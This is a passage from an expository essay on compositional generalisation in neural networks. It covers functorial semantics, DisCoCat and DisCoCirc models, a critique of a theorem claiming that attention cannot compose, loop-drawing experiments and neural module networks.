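2. Suppose they agree on all recipes of n steps. A recipe of n + 1 steps consists of an n-step recipe r followed by a primitive p, so M(r ; p) = M(r) ; M(p) = ∇(r) ; ∇(p) = ∇(r ; p).

The outer equalities hold because M and ∇ are functors, and the middle one combines the assumption about r with the check on p. Four checks are therefore enough for all 78,732 ten-step recipes and every longer one. The argument also covers diagrams with parallel wires if the functor preserves side-by-side combination, because such diagrams split into slices with one box each. Covering every recipe with a few checks is the main promise of the categorical approach, and it comes close to the guarantee Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded.

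The induction assumes that the parts are right, and training on whole recipes may not ensure this. For example, the closure of a training set containing reverse-then-double and drop-then-sum includes all 36 three-step recipes. A functor could send *reverse* to "reverse and double" and *double* to "do nothing". It would get both training recipes right but fail on double-then-drop, because it would not double the list. So a functor can still violate Duneau's second condition unless the training set determines what each part does, as it would if the four one-step recipes were added.

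A network also usually encodes a list as a vector, a row of numbers, and works on that. Let e be the encoding. The network's version of a step p is faithful if doing the real step ∇(p) and then encoding gives the same vector as encoding and then doing the network's step M(p), or ∇(p) ; e = e ; M(p). If this holds for every primitive, the same induction shows that it holds for every recipe. Category theorists call a translation of this kind between two functors a natural transformation.

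### Equal procedures need equal images

In a free category, any four functions with the right input and output types define a functor. Relations narrow the choice. If reverse-then-double and double-then-reverse are the same procedure, the model's versions have to satisfy

M(reverse) ; M(double) = M(double) ; M(reverse).

Only the listed equations need checking, because every other equation follows by replacing one side of a listed equation with the other inside a longer recipe, and a functor preserves such replacements.

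Suppose a learned *double* multiplies the first number in a list by exactly 2 and the others by 2.01. On [1, 2, 3], double-then-reverse gives [6.03, 4.02, 2], while reverse-then-double gives [6, 4.02, 2.01]. The two results should be equal, so the mismatch reveals an error. But a *double* that multiplies every number by 3 gives the same result in either order, so passing this test doesn't show that each learned procedure is correct.

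In *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) define an AI model as a compositional model, which consists of types, primitive steps and any equations between them, together with a functor that gives each type and step a concrete implementation. If the parts have meanings that people understand, the equations can explain an output. For example, reverse-reverse-double-sum simplifies to double-sum, so the two must give the same total for every list. They leave open how to learn such structure from data.

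### Neural networks as arrows

An arrow so far has been a fixed procedure, whereas a neural network changes as it learns. A parametric map handles this by taking the network's adjustable numbers, its parameters, as a second input. It consists of a set P of possible parameter settings and a function f: P × A → B. Given another parametric map g: Q × B → C, doing f and then g is the parametric map

h(p, q, x) = g(q, f(p, x)).

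The combined network has both sets of parameters. For example, if f(p, x) = p · x and g(q, y) = y + q, then h(p, q, x) = p · x + q, and training has to set both p and q.

By this formula, a recipe that doubles a list three times would have three separate sets of parameters for doubling, and nothing would keep them equal. A designer can make all three steps use the same *double* by giving them the same parameters p, which is called weight tying. For two steps, this turns f(q, f(p, x)) into f(p, f(p, x)). A functor requires weight tying because it maps the word "double" to the same function wherever the word appears.

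### Categorical deep learning

Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues (2024) start from parametric maps in *Position* and propose category theory as a general theory of neural network designs. Designers usually describe a network either by the constraints it should satisfy or by the operations it performs, and Gavranović and colleagues want one language for both.

Their main precedent is geometric deep learning, which derives designs from symmetries. For an image network, the constraint might be that shifting the picture and then processing it gives the same result as processing it and then shifting the output. Solving that constraint for linear layers leads to convolutional networks. This works for operations that can be undone, like shifts and rotations, but many steps in ordinary algorithms lose information. *Drop*, for example, removes a number that nobody can recover from the result.

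Categorical deep learning replaces symmetries with more general structure-preserving maps. In the case of lists, a function f that consumes a list one item at a time satisfies two equations:

f(empty list) = r₀
f(h followed by t) = r₁(h, f(t)).

For *sum*, r₀ is zero and r₁ is addition, so the sum of [1, 2, 3] is 1 + (2 + (3 + 0)). For any choice of r₀ and r₁, exactly one function f satisfies both equations. If r₁ is a small learned network, f is a recurrent network that applies r₁ at every item. If r₀ and r₁ were correct, f would be correct on lists of every length, so it would be productive by construction.

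So far the theory has mostly redescribed known designs. Gavranović and colleagues recover the constraints of geometric deep learning, derive recurrent and tree-shaped networks, and give a formal account of when weight tying is legitimate. They support their position with derivations instead of trained networks. They only hypothesise that the theory will lead to networks that can learn only well-typed functions, or that learn verifiably correct arguments and code. Well-typedness would be a modest guarantee, since a network that returns a list unchanged when asked to reverse it still has the right type. The results also depend on choosing the right category, much as geometric deep learning depends on choosing the right symmetries. The theory has not yet produced a new design that generalises better than those engineers found without it.

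### Visible parts and as-if parts

A model can be a functor by construction or only behave like one. Duneau calls a model syntactically compositional if it parses the input and then applies a functor g to the parse, so we can look up what g assigns to each part. A model is semantically compositional if its answers match those that some such g would produce, whether or not we can find g inside the model.

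With a syntactically compositional model, an engineer can test fragments that are not complete inputs, such as "to the park" in a story about people moving around. The induction also applies directly, because the engineer can check each part. If a model is at best semantically compositional, the engineer can only compare its answers on a finite sample with those of a standard already known to be compositional.

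The difference matters for Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language with only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. Minds that store the four as a list behave perfectly systematically. But the list, like the phrase book, doesn't explain why every such mind has all four sentences rather than only three. Analysing the sentences into two terms and a relation does explain it.

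### DisCoCat

Grammar can supply the syntax for a functor. DisCoCat, a "compositional distributional" model of language that Bob Coecke and colleagues developed from 2008, combines grammar with word vectors based on the contexts in which each word occurs. *Categorical Tools for Natural Language Processing* (de Felice, 2022) describes the grammar as a free category of string diagrams, with a functor that computes the meaning of each diagram numerically.

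A noun has one wire. A transitive verb has three, one for its subject, one for its object and one for the sentence it produces. In the diagram of "John loves Mary", the outer wires of "loves" join the wires of the two nouns, and the sentence wire remains free. The functor turns nouns into vectors and the verb into a table of numbers, and it turns a joined wire into "multiply the matching entries and add up". If the sentence's meaning is a single number, the result is

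Σᵢⱼ subjectᵢ · verbᵢⱼ · objectⱼ.

Let John be the vector (1, 0) and Mary (0, 1), and let the table for "loves" contain a 1 in row 1, column 2, and zeros elsewhere. Then "John loves Mary" comes out as 1 and "Mary loves John" as 0, so the same three words have different meanings in a different order. If Jack is (0.8, 0.2), a vector close to John's, "Jack loves Mary" comes out as 0.8. The grammar determines how the word meanings combine, and the vectors let similar words give similar results.

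If nouns and sentences both have 300 dimensions, the table for a single transitive verb needs 300 × 300 × 300 = 27 million numbers. Evaluating these models is intractable for arbitrary diagrams, but de Felice proves that it becomes tractable when the diagrams come from a dependency grammar, which links each word to the word it depends on. The functor can also map to a different category, which turns the same grammar into a database query, a quantum circuit or a recurrent network. DisCoCirc, the later version that Duneau tested, extends the idea to whole stories. Each person or thing is a wire, and each sentence is a process that acts on the wires.

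DisCoCat gets its composition from a grammar that linguists wrote down. It doesn't address why human minds should be organised this way.

### Phillips and Wilson's explanation of systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that symbolic theories answered that question and connectionist ones didn't. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's objection that symbolic theories have the same gap. For example, a grammar could have just two sentence patterns, "John loves X" and "X loves Mary", where X is either John or Mary. It builds sentences from parts and allows both people in both roles, yet it cannot produce "Mary loves John". A symbolic theorist therefore has to add the assumption that minds don't use such grammars. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that these grammars are more complicated than the systematic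 one and need a special reason, so that symbolic systems are systematic by default.

In *Categorial Compositionality*, Phillips and Wilson (2010) wanted a theory from which systematicity follows without such an addition. They took their standard from Aizawa, who compared ad hoc assumptions to the epicycles that astronomers once added to keep the Earth at the centre of the planets' orbits.

Their explanation uses the product of two types. A product of A and B is a type A × B with two arrows, first: A × B → A and second: A × B → B, that extract the parts. For any type Z with arrows f: Z → A and g: Z → B, exactly one arrow u: Z → A × B satisfies u ; first = f and u ; second = g.

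Let Z be the set of sentences someone might hear, f the arrow that picks out the lover, and g the arrow that picks out the beloved. Then u must send "John loves Mary" to (John, Mary) and "Mary loves John" to (Mary, John), since any other pair would give the wrong lover or the wrong beloved. A mind could instead store the beloved first, with the extracting arrows exchanged, but it could not change the order from sentence to sentence, because the extracting arrows are the same for all of them. So a mind that can represent one sentence this way can represent the other. The uniqueness property is an instance of an adjunction, a matching between two functors that pairs each arrow of one kind with exactly one arrow of another.

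Phillips and Wilson apply the same pattern to a rule-learning experiment. Participants saw a three-letter string and a shape and had to predict another string. In one task, a square swapped NEJ with POB and KEF with BEJ, while a circle swapped NEJ with BEJ and POB with KEF. Later tasks used new strings and shapes in the same arrangement. Two trials were enough to match the new items to the old ones, and the arrangement then determined the remaining answers. With practice, 48 participants averaged 2.00 errors per eight trials for one kind of arrangement and 2.67 for another, close to the best possible score. In the categorical account, the two informative trials determine a unique structure-preserving map from the old task to the new one.

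One objection is that this redescribes systematicity instead of explaining it. Systematicity follows if a mind represents relations as products, but it also follows if a mind uses the right grammar. The three sentences that the defective grammar produces form a set, and category theory does not forbid a mind from working with that set. Phillips and Wilson answer that adjunctions are central to their theory and that types are built into it, so neither assumption is ad hoc. This shows that the assumptions belong to category theory, but does not show that they are true of minds. Aizawa's first reaction, in *A New Account of the Systematicity of Thought*, was that the real issue is whether the account meets the explanatory standard. Phillips (2021), in *A category theory principle for cognitive science*, argues that it does, because a universal construction such as the product is the best available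 in its context and so explains why cognition is systematic. But *Categorial Compositionality III* leaves open how such constructions arise as minds evolve and develop.

The other objection is that the theory doesn't explain the choice of category, and products differ between categories. In the category whose types are numbers, with an arrow from p to q whenever p ≤ q, the product of 3 and 5 is 3, not a pair. *Towards a (meta-)mathematical theory of consciousness* (2024) notes that a universal construction in one category may not exist in another. Phillips and Wilson conceded in 2010 that their theory asserts which elements belong to which type, and by 2016 they described explaining the choice of category as the ultimate challenge. The problem is worse where people are only partly systematic, as in much of language. For these cases, Phillips and Wilson (2011), in *Categorial Compositionality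 II*, extend the theory with other universal constructions, and restricted versions of the product can exclude the combinations that people don't make. Because theorists can choose the restriction, they can more easily fit whatever pattern they find.

Phillips and Wilson had argued in earlier work that children begin to handle products at about the age of five. If so, the account predicts that younger children are not systematic, although in 2010 no one had tested this directly. For now, the account replaces the question of why minds have systematic grammars with the question of why minds use universal constructions. This is progress if a single answer to the second question covers sentences, rule learning and other abilities, and Phillips and Wilson have shown how one might cover the first two.

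### When the functor is only approximate

The induction needs parts that are exactly right, and learned parts seldom are. If each step succeeds with probability 0.95, independently of the others, ten steps all succeed with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. Longer procedures demand much better parts:

| Accuracy of each step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 61% |
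| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 95% |

Independence is a strong assumption. If all the steps fail on the same 5% of lists, perhaps the very long ones, a ten-step recipe still succeeds 95% of the time. Later steps can also hide a mistake. If *reverse* puts the numbers in the wrong order and *sum* comes next, the total is still correct.

For steps that are slightly off, as opposed to right or wrong, the error depends on what later steps do to it. Suppose each learned step is within ε of the correct step on any input, and each correct step magnifies a difference between two inputs by at most a factor L. If the error after n steps is Eₙ, then

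Eₙ₊₁ ≤ L · Eₙ + ε,

because the next step magnifies the old error and adds its own. For steps like *reverse*, which move numbers without changing them, L is 1 and ten steps give an error of at most 10ε. For *double*, L is 2 and ten steps can give 1,023ε. With ε = 0.1, ten doublings of the number 3 should give 3,072 but could be off by as much as 102.3. If every correct value is a whole number, rounding after each step removes the problem entirely, since an error of 0.1 never survives it. This is a practical reason to pass clean, discrete results from one step to the next.

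The bound also assumes that a learned step is within ε on *any* input, including the slightly wrong outputs of earlier steps. Training usually covers only correct inputs, so after one mistake the next step may receive an input unlike any it was trained on, and its accuracy may fall well below 95%. Even a correct intermediate result can be unfamiliar, like the six-letter strings on which the recurrent network of Hupkes and colleagues failed.

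Errors in the parts can also be systematic. Duneau's story models are functors by construction, yet their accuracy fell as the stories got longer. When she inspected the parts of one model, she found it had learned to answer something closer to "Is somebody in the park?" than "Is Andrew in the park?" The two questions often have the same answer in a short story, but less often in a longer one, where more people pass through the park.

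## Should composition be built into the network?

Duneau's story models compose by design and still make mistakes, because training has to supply the parts. Transformers and most other networks have no such design. Sargsyan (2026), in *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types*, argues that this is why they fail on new combinations of familiar parts, and that making them bigger won't help. The argument goes like this:

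1. A network that composes reliably handles the parts of its input separately. Its output for a combined input w₁·w₂ is its output for w₁ joined to its output for w₂, or D(w₁·w₂) = D(w₁) ⊕ D(w₂). This makes D a functor that preserves side-by-side combination.
2. Such a network also treats two inputs alike if they amount to the same thing, as reverse-then-double and double-then-reverse do.
3. Attention, the central operation of a Transformer, lets every part of the input affect the output for every other part. No setting of its weights can satisfy both requirements.
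4. So attention can't be compositional, and engineers should build composition into the design instead.

If the argument works, no training method can fix the problem. The argument depends mostly on step 3, which Sargsyan states as a theorem.

### Attention and the theorem

A Transformer turns each word of its input into a vector h and then updates these vectors several times. In an attention step, it multiplies each vector by three learned matrices, Q, K and V, to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query of word i with the key of every word j:

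scoreᵢⱼ = (Qhᵢ · Khⱼ) / √d

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and d is the length of the vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into weights αᵢⱼ by raising e to each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 2 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The weights add to 1, and none is exactly zero. The network then adds the weighted sum of all the values, Σⱼ αᵢⱼVhⱼ, to hᵢ. This lets "twice" in "jump twice" pick up information about "jump". Between attention steps, a feed-forward layer (a small network) processes each word's vector separately.

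For the theorem, the inputs are words spelled with letters such as a and b, and some different words amount to the same thing. Suppose that ab and ba do. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Assume that some Transformer T meets both requirements. Since ab and ba are equivalent, T(ab) = T(ba).
2. Put another word w in front of each. By the first requirement, T(w·ab) = T(w) ⊕ T(ab) = T(w) ⊕ T(ba) = T(w·ba).
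3. But the letters of w attend to the letters that follow them. Those letters differ between the two inputs, so their keys differ, so the weights differ, and so do the outputs at w's positions. Then T(w·ab) ≠ T(w·ba), which contradicts step 2.

### Problems with the proof

The last step doesn't follow. If the value matrix V is zero, attention adds nothing to any vector, whatever the attention weights are. The feed-forward layers then process each letter separately, and the output for a word is the outputs for its letters joined together, which meets the first requirement. Even with a non-zero V, different keys need not produce different outputs. In a Transformer that ignores word order, ab and ba contribute the same terms to the sum in a different order. A later layer might also discard the difference.

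Sargsyan checked the core results with Cubical Agda, a program that verifies proofs. The verified result is the abstract statement that a network which mixes information between all segments can't also compose them strictly. The claim that softmax attention always mixes information this way was not verified. It relies on the attention weights being positive, which is not enough to guarantee mixing, as the zero matrix shows.

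The second requirement has a different problem. Sargsyan recommends the transport decoder, which has a small network for each letter and joins their outputs in the order of the word. Its task is to draw closed curves. On a torus, the surface of a doughnut, a is a loop one way round and b is a loop the other way. The decoder's curve for ab goes round a first and its curve for ba goes round b first, so the curves are different. The positive theorem allows this because one curve can be continuously deformed into the other, but the theorem against attention requires the two outputs to be equal.

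No network that draws these loops correctly could meet that standard. If "a then b" and "b then a" were exactly the same curve, the two loops would have to retrace a common path, which is impossible for loops that go round the torus in different directions. A network could satisfy both requirements by never leaving the starting point, but a Transformer with all-zero weights can do that too. If we allow deformations for both designs, a Transformer with V = 0 and large enough feed-forward layers passes on the torus, because it is then a transport decoder.

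A weaker theorem in Sargsyan's appendix, which drops the second requirement, still holds. For "generic" parameters, meaning all but exceptional settings like V = 0, the output at w's positions depends on what comes after w. This is true of ordinary trained Transformers, but it rules out only exact separation. Sargsyan accepts that a Transformer can learn to compose approximately, and that whether it still does so on longer inputs is an empirical question.

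If a word gives its own key a score 10 points higher than any other word's, one other word gets about 0.005% of the weight, but a thousand others together get about 4%. So Sargsyan is right that leaks of weight to other words, too small to notice in training, could grow with length. But if the network must choose between discrete outputs, such as the actions in SCAN, a small disturbance to the scores leaves the choice unchanged, just as rounding removed small errors from the doubled numbers. A network that is only approximately a functor on the inside can therefore still give exactly right answers.

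I think the bigger problem is in step 1 of the argument. Sargsyan extends the conclusion to SCAN, where networks that had learned "jump" failed on "jump twice". But "twice" has no answer of its own to add after the answer to "jump", because its effect depends on what is being repeated. SCAN has a compositional syntax, and the functor for it works on parses, in which "twice" takes a procedure as its input. A network that handled each word separately and joined the results could never learn the task. The first failures on SCAN also didn't require attention, since Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, whose design doesn't depend on it.

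Whether attention is a functor also depends on the categories. *Self-Attention as a Parametric Endofunctor* (2025) constructs a functor from vector spaces to vector spaces out of the linear part of attention, which computes the queries, keys and values. This does not conflict with Sargsyan's claim, because that functor preserves the composition of linear maps and does not involve joining words.

### Drawing loops

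The experiments test the two designs side by side. A network reads a word such as aab and has to output points along a closed curve that goes twice round loop a and then once round loop b. Sargsyan used three shapes:

- **The torus**, where the order of the letters makes no difference up to deformation.
- **The wedge of circles**, which is two circles touching at one point. Here ab and ba are always different.
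- **The Klein bottle**, a closed surface with only one side. Going round b reverses the direction of a, which gives the relation b·a·b⁻¹ = a⁻¹, where b⁻¹ means going round b backwards.

The networks trained on words of at most two letters. There are six such words for the torus and the wedge (a, b, aa, ab, ba and bb) and 16 for the Klein bottle, where letters can also run backwards. Each training word came with 1,000 slightly noisy example curves. The test words had up to ten letters.

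The transport decoder learns a 32-point loop for each letter. A second version, the homotopy decoder, adds a small network that learns to deform one side of the Klein bottle's relation into the other. The comparison models included Transformers, a recurrent network and a "cover decoder", which draws the whole curve at once from the number of times each letter occurs. On the torus and the Klein bottle, the Transformers had the correct number of turns built in, because an unconstrained Transformer never got it right.

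The error measure is the Chamfer distance. It averages the squared distance from each point on the drawn curve to the nearest point on the correct curve, does the same from the correct curve to the drawn one, and then averages the two results. For the test scores, Sargsyan first cut both curves into one piece per letter and compared matching pieces.

On the torus, the two built-in designs had errors of 0.77 to 0.80 at length ten, against 1.54 to 2.09 for the others, some of which had three times as many parameters. All the networks reached about the same training loss. But an error of 0.77 corresponds to a typical distance of about 0.9, and the tube of the torus has a radius of only 0.8, so none of them drew very accurate loops. The two built-in designs also didn't compose letters in order here. They counted the a's and b's and drew all the a's first, and the longer test words also had all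 their a's first.

On the wedge, the gap was much wider:

| Network | Error, 2 letters | Error, 6 letters | Error, 10 letters | Pieces on the right circle, 2 letters | Pieces on the right circle, 10 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.152 | 0.411 | 0.537 | 33% | 14% |
| Recurrent | 0.010 | 0.173 | 0.297 | 67% | 11% |
| Transport decoder | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.054 | 100% | 100% |

Sargsyan concludes that the Transformer can't represent the order of the letters even at lengths it trained on. To check whether it just needed more training, Sargsyan retrained the rival models for twice as long at a lower learning rate, but the Transformer's error at ten letters fell only to 0.491 and the recurrent network's to 0.282.

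The training loss offers another explanation. It was the Chamfer distance between whole curves, which ignores the order of the points. The correct curves for ab and ba consist of the same two circles, so the loss was the same whichever circle a network drew first. The test did depend on order, because it cut the curves into consecutive pieces. The transport decoder gets the order right without learning it, but the other networks couldn't learn it from this loss, however long they trained. The results fit this explanation. The Transformer's training loss was 0.0030, close to the transport decoder's 0.0023, but its piece-by-piece error at two letters was 76 times as high.

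The scores of 11% and 14% for choosing the right circle are also oddly low, since choosing at random would get about half the pieces right. They suggest that the measure is picking up something besides confusion between two circles. The transport decoder's own error also rose 27-fold between two letters and ten, although the theory predicts a roughly constant error per letter. One possible reason is that every network's output is thinned to 64 points, which leaves only about six per letter at length ten.

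Sargsyan offers a second reason for the Transformer's trouble on the wedge. The number of successive steps needed to multiply out a sequence of moves can grow with the sequence's length, while a Transformer has a fixed number of layers. This can't explain much here, because each piece of a loop on the wedge depends only on its own letter, so drawing the loop doesn't require the running product.

The Klein bottle result is more convincing, since it compares two versions of the same design. These are the errors at ten letters:

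| Network | Words with all a's before b's | Other words |
|---|---|---|
| Cover decoder | 1.57 | 1.96 |
| Transformer with turns built in | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| Transport decoder | 0.84 | 1.52 |
| Homotopy decoder | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Adding the learned relation cut the error by 46% on words where the relation matters and made almost no difference on the rest, so the improvement didn't come only from the extra network's added capacity.

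In all these experiments, the winning network had a lot of prior knowledge built in or supplied to it. On the wedge, the correct curve for a word is by definition the loop for its first letter, then the loop for its second, and so on. The transport decoder builds curves in exactly this way, so it only had to learn the shape of two circles. On the Klein bottle, Sargsyan specified which two words were equivalent, so the homotopy decoder only had to learn the deformation. The experiments are good evidence that correct prior knowledge helps a lot when there are only six or 16 training words. They don't show that attention couldn't learn the same structure from suitable data and a loss that takes order into account.

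### Building in grammar

Joining curves end to end suits few tasks. DisCoCirc builds in a richer structure, taken from grammar, in which each person or place has a wire and each verb is a box on the wires of those it involves. To answer "Is Bill in the kitchen?", the model compares the story with the statements "Bill is in the kitchen" and "Bill is not in the kitchen", ignoring everyone else's wires, and picks the statement that overlaps more with the story.

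The boxes can be quantum circuits or ordinary neural networks. In the quantum version, each wire carries a qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, and the boxes are adjustable operations on qubits. *Scalable and interpretable quantum natural language processing* (Duneau, Bruhn and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test on stories about people who walk, turn, follow each other or go the opposite way. The models had to decide whether two of the people end up going in the same direction, and they trained on stories with up to eight people. With two possible directions, the quantum model got 100% right on stories with up to 20 people, and its accuracy did not drop significantly on a sample with up to 30, run on a real quantum computer. With four directions, it stayed above 80% on stories with up to 20 people.

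A Transformer, a recurrent network and GPT-4 (in April 2024) scored around 50% on the larger stories, which is what guessing would give. Duneau and colleagues say the comparison isn't fair. Their model replaced every name with "person", while names made up about 60% of the other trained networks' vocabulary. They also defined some relations for it in advance, making turning right the reverse of turning left, and "goes in the opposite direction of" the same as "follows" and then "turns around". The Transformer also got only about 66% of its training stories right, so its failure on larger ones is weak evidence about compositional generalisation.

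The quantum model had an error that its perfect score didn't reveal. Its "turn around" was a few degrees off a half-turn, and the errors added up when the turn was repeated. Turning around 30 times should leave a person facing the same way, but in the model it amounted to roughly one turn. Duneau and colleagues found that the model had learned to accommodate this error. The relation between left and right turns can't drift like this because it is built into the model.

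Duneau's 2025 study used a harder set of stories, from a collection of reading tests called bAbI. People move between rooms and pick things up or drop them, and the model has to say whether somebody is in a given room. This time the rival to the quantum version was a neural version with the same grammar, so the two differed only in what filled the boxes. The compositionality scores use the formula from the definition, so a model that got everything right would score 1:

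| Test | What was new | Quantum | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | longer stories | about 0.52 | about 0.52 |
| Substitutivity | more synonyms, such as "went" and "journeyed" | about 0.65 | about 0.65 |
| Systematicity | new pairings of people and places | above 0.6 | at most 0.5 |

On the first two tests, both versions got 90–97% of the training stories and 70–80% of the test stories right. On new pairings, one of the neural models fell to chance.

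To test for overgeneralisation, Duneau gave some of the training stories wrong answers. The quantum model mostly stuck to the rule when up to 30% of the answers were wrong, but began to fit the wrong answers substantially at 40%. The neural model showed no clear trend. Its accuracy dropped about as much on new stories of familiar lengths when all the training answers were correct as when half were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising stories.

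The built-in grammar did make the models local by construction, so a phrase contributes the same thing wherever it occurs. The order of two sentences about different people and places doesn't matter, because both orders produce the same diagram. Engineers can also inspect the parts, as Duneau did when she traced one quantum model's mistakes to confusion over who was in the park.

But the grammar didn't ensure that the boxes did the right thing, or even that they could. In the model that Duneau examined, the verbs of movement should all have meant the same, but they fell into two groups, and those in the larger group barely changed a person's state. Going to the kitchen and then the park should leave Andrew in the same state as going straight to the park, but the model's two results overlapped by only about half. Duneau finds this unsurprising because the model's operations are reversible,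 so they keep a trace of where Andrew was before, and the task requires discarding it. The systematicity scores also suggest that correct grammar isn't enough, since two models with identical grammar got different results on new pairings.

Some researchers now train models with built-in composition in stages. *Mu-DisCoCat* (2026) applies the older DisCoCat design to images and captions. It first learns to represent single objects, then freezes those representations and learns the relations between objects. In simulation, it was more accurate on new relational combinations than a version of CLIP, a widely used network that matches images to text.

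### Guarantees and freedom

The case for building composition into the network is that practice can't guarantee generalisation. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) argues that practising on a wider range of structures may extend the range on which a network succeeds, but doesn't ensure success beyond it. It suggests that explicit structure, such as symbolic constraints or a step that verifies rules, could in principle supply what is missing. Fodor and Pylyshyn called for such structure long ago, and a transport decoder provides it for joining loops.

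Building composition into a network prevents it from learning anything that doesn't fit the built-in rule. A transport decoder can choose only one shape per letter, and those shapes determine everything else about its curves. The cover decoder can choose a new shape for every combination of counts, which Sargsyan calls "the freedom to be incoherent". That freedom also lets it learn exceptions. A translator that strictly combines the meanings of words can get an idiom right only if someone adds the idiom as a separate part. And if the designer builds in the wrong rule, training can't correct it, as with a network that processes "jump" and "twice" separately.

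For language, nobody has the right rules to build in. Duneau thinks English is probably not quite compositional under any grammar we'd want to use, and she restricted the stories to a simple fragment that is. Even for this fragment, she had to write the diagrams by hand, starting from a parser's output. Sargsyan says the method can't be applied to natural language until someone formalises its compositional structure.

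There is evidence that ordinary attention networks can learn to compose. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained small Transformers on sums in which some numbers appear directly and others through variables. The networks handled unseen combinations of variables and numbers, and they used the same internal addition module for both kinds of number. Moisio and colleagues, whose Transformers generalised well when the training data were diverse enough, think it is too early to blame the architecture until the same failures appear across several kinds of task or someone finds a defect in how Transformers work. Sargsyan's theorem was an attempt to find such a defect, but I don't think it succeeds.

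Training can also encourage composition without enforcing it. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) measures how far a Transformer's internal representation of a combination is from a combination of its representations of the parts. Adding this error to the training loss improved generalisation. The network can still break the pattern where the data require it, so composition is not guaranteed, and the designer still has to specify the parts.

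How much structure to build into the network therefore depends on how much the designer already knows about the task. For a recipe, an assembly plan or a communication protocol, someone has already written down the steps and how they connect, so building them in takes little work and rules out a class of errors. If nobody knows the parts, the network has to learn them.

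## Learning separate modules and connecting them

Designers who can't specify the parts of a task can still divide a model into modules and let training determine what each module does.

### What counts as a module

A module is a separately identifiable part of a learned system that performs one procedure and can be reused. A description of a module covers what it does on its own, its inputs and outputs (its interface), and where else it does the same job. Mendez and Eaton (2022), in *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks*, compare modules to functions in a computer program, each of which handles one subproblem and passes its output on. For instance, a system could locate the youngest dog in a picture by using one module to find the dogs, another to estimate their ages and a third to report the position of the youngest.

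A layer of a neural network usually doesn't qualify as a module. The third layer of a twelve-layer network, for example, has an input and an output, but it rarely does a job that anyone can name, and it works only between the second and fourth layers. Dividing a network into blocks doesn't by itself make the blocks modules. Béna and Goodman found that separating the parts of small recurrent networks did not guarantee that the parts specialised, as Marincat (2026) recounts in *What You Can't See Is What You Learn*.

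A good way to test whether a module really doubles lists is to replace it with another module that does and check that the rest of the system works as before.

### Finding, choosing and connecting

Learning with modules involves three problems. *Finding* modules means deciding which procedures they should perform and training them to perform those procedures. *Choosing* means picking the modules that a new task needs. *Connecting* means putting them in the right order and making sure that each can use the output of the one before it.

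Learning the modules and choosing which one to use for each task depend on each other. Suppose a system has two untrained modules and two tasks, doubling a number and adding ten to it. To train one module to double numbers, the system has to know that the doubling examples belong to that module. But it can only judge which module suits a task by how well each one performs, and neither does anything useful yet.

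A system that always picks the better module can easily get stuck using one module for everything. If module 1 happens to start out slightly better at both tasks, it receives all the examples. It then learns to give an answer halfway between the two correct ones, so that for the number 4 it returns 11, when doubling should give 8 and adding ten should give 14. Module 2 gets no training, so it never becomes good enough to be picked.

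Researchers have escaped the circle either by supplying one of the answers or by guessing both and improving them together.

### Wiring from a parser

In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) specified which modules to use and how to connect them. Their system answers questions about images, and most of its modules pass each other a heat map that marks part of the image.

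| Module | Takes | Gives |
|---|---|---|
| attend[red] | image | map of the red things |
| re-attend[above] | map | map shifted upwards |
| combine[and] | two maps | map of where they overlap |
| measure[is] | map | yes or no |
| classify[colour] | image and map | name of a colour |

For the question "Is there a red shape above a circle?", the system works as follows:

1. A standard grammar parser finds the structure of the question, roughly is(red, above(circle)).
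2. Fixed rules turn the structure into a network. The innermost words become attend modules, "above" becomes a re-attend module, a combine module merges the two branches, and a yes-or-no question ends in a measure module.
3. One attend module marks the red shapes and another marks the circles. The re-attend module shifts the circle map upwards, the combine module keeps the overlap with the red map, and the measure module checks whether anything is left.

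In the language of string diagrams, the parse is the diagram and the modules fill its boxes.

Training uses only images, questions and final answers, with no direct instruction that attend[red] should find red things. But the same module appears in many questions, combined with different modules, and finding red things is the behaviour that works in all of them. On a set of questions about abstract shapes, eight modules were combined into 164 different networks during training, and the system outperformed competing systems by up to 25 percentage points.

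The parser also reduces "What is flying?" and "What are flying?" to the same structure, although the right answers might be "kite" and "kites". Andreas and colleagues therefore added a recurrent network that processes the whole question. That network can also predict that a bear is brown without using the picture, so a correct answer doesn't always come from composing modules.

The parser often failed on longer questions. *Deep Compositional Question Answering* had used short ones, but *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) applied the same parser to CLEVR, a test set of longer questions about simple objects. For many of them, the parser fell back on a default structure equivalent to "what thing", so the resulting network ignored the structure of the question. For "What material is the big purple cylinder?", none of the fragments the parser produced mentioned the cylinder.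 Even perfect modules would not have helped, because they were connected wrongly. In *Learning to Reason*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017) replaced the parser with a network that learns to predict how the modules should be connected, and made nearly 50% fewer errors on CLEVR than the best attention-based systems of the time.

### Learning which step comes next

A parser doesn't help when the input isn't a sentence or when grammar doesn't reveal the steps. *Automatically Composing Representation Transformations as a Means for Generalization* (Chang, Levine and colleagues, 2018) introduces a "compositional recursive learner" that discovers the order of steps by trial and error. It must read an arithmetic expression in one of five languages and give the last digit of the answer in a specified language.

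At each step, a controller chooses a module and where in the current expression to apply it. Some modules reduce three neighbouring symbols to one, and others translate every symbol. For 3 + 4 × 7, the controller should first reduce 4 × 7 to 8, the last digit of 28, then reduce 3 + 8 to 1, and then translate the 1. Each result becomes the next expression until the controller stops. The controller receives a reward that depends on the final answer, minus a small penalty for every step.

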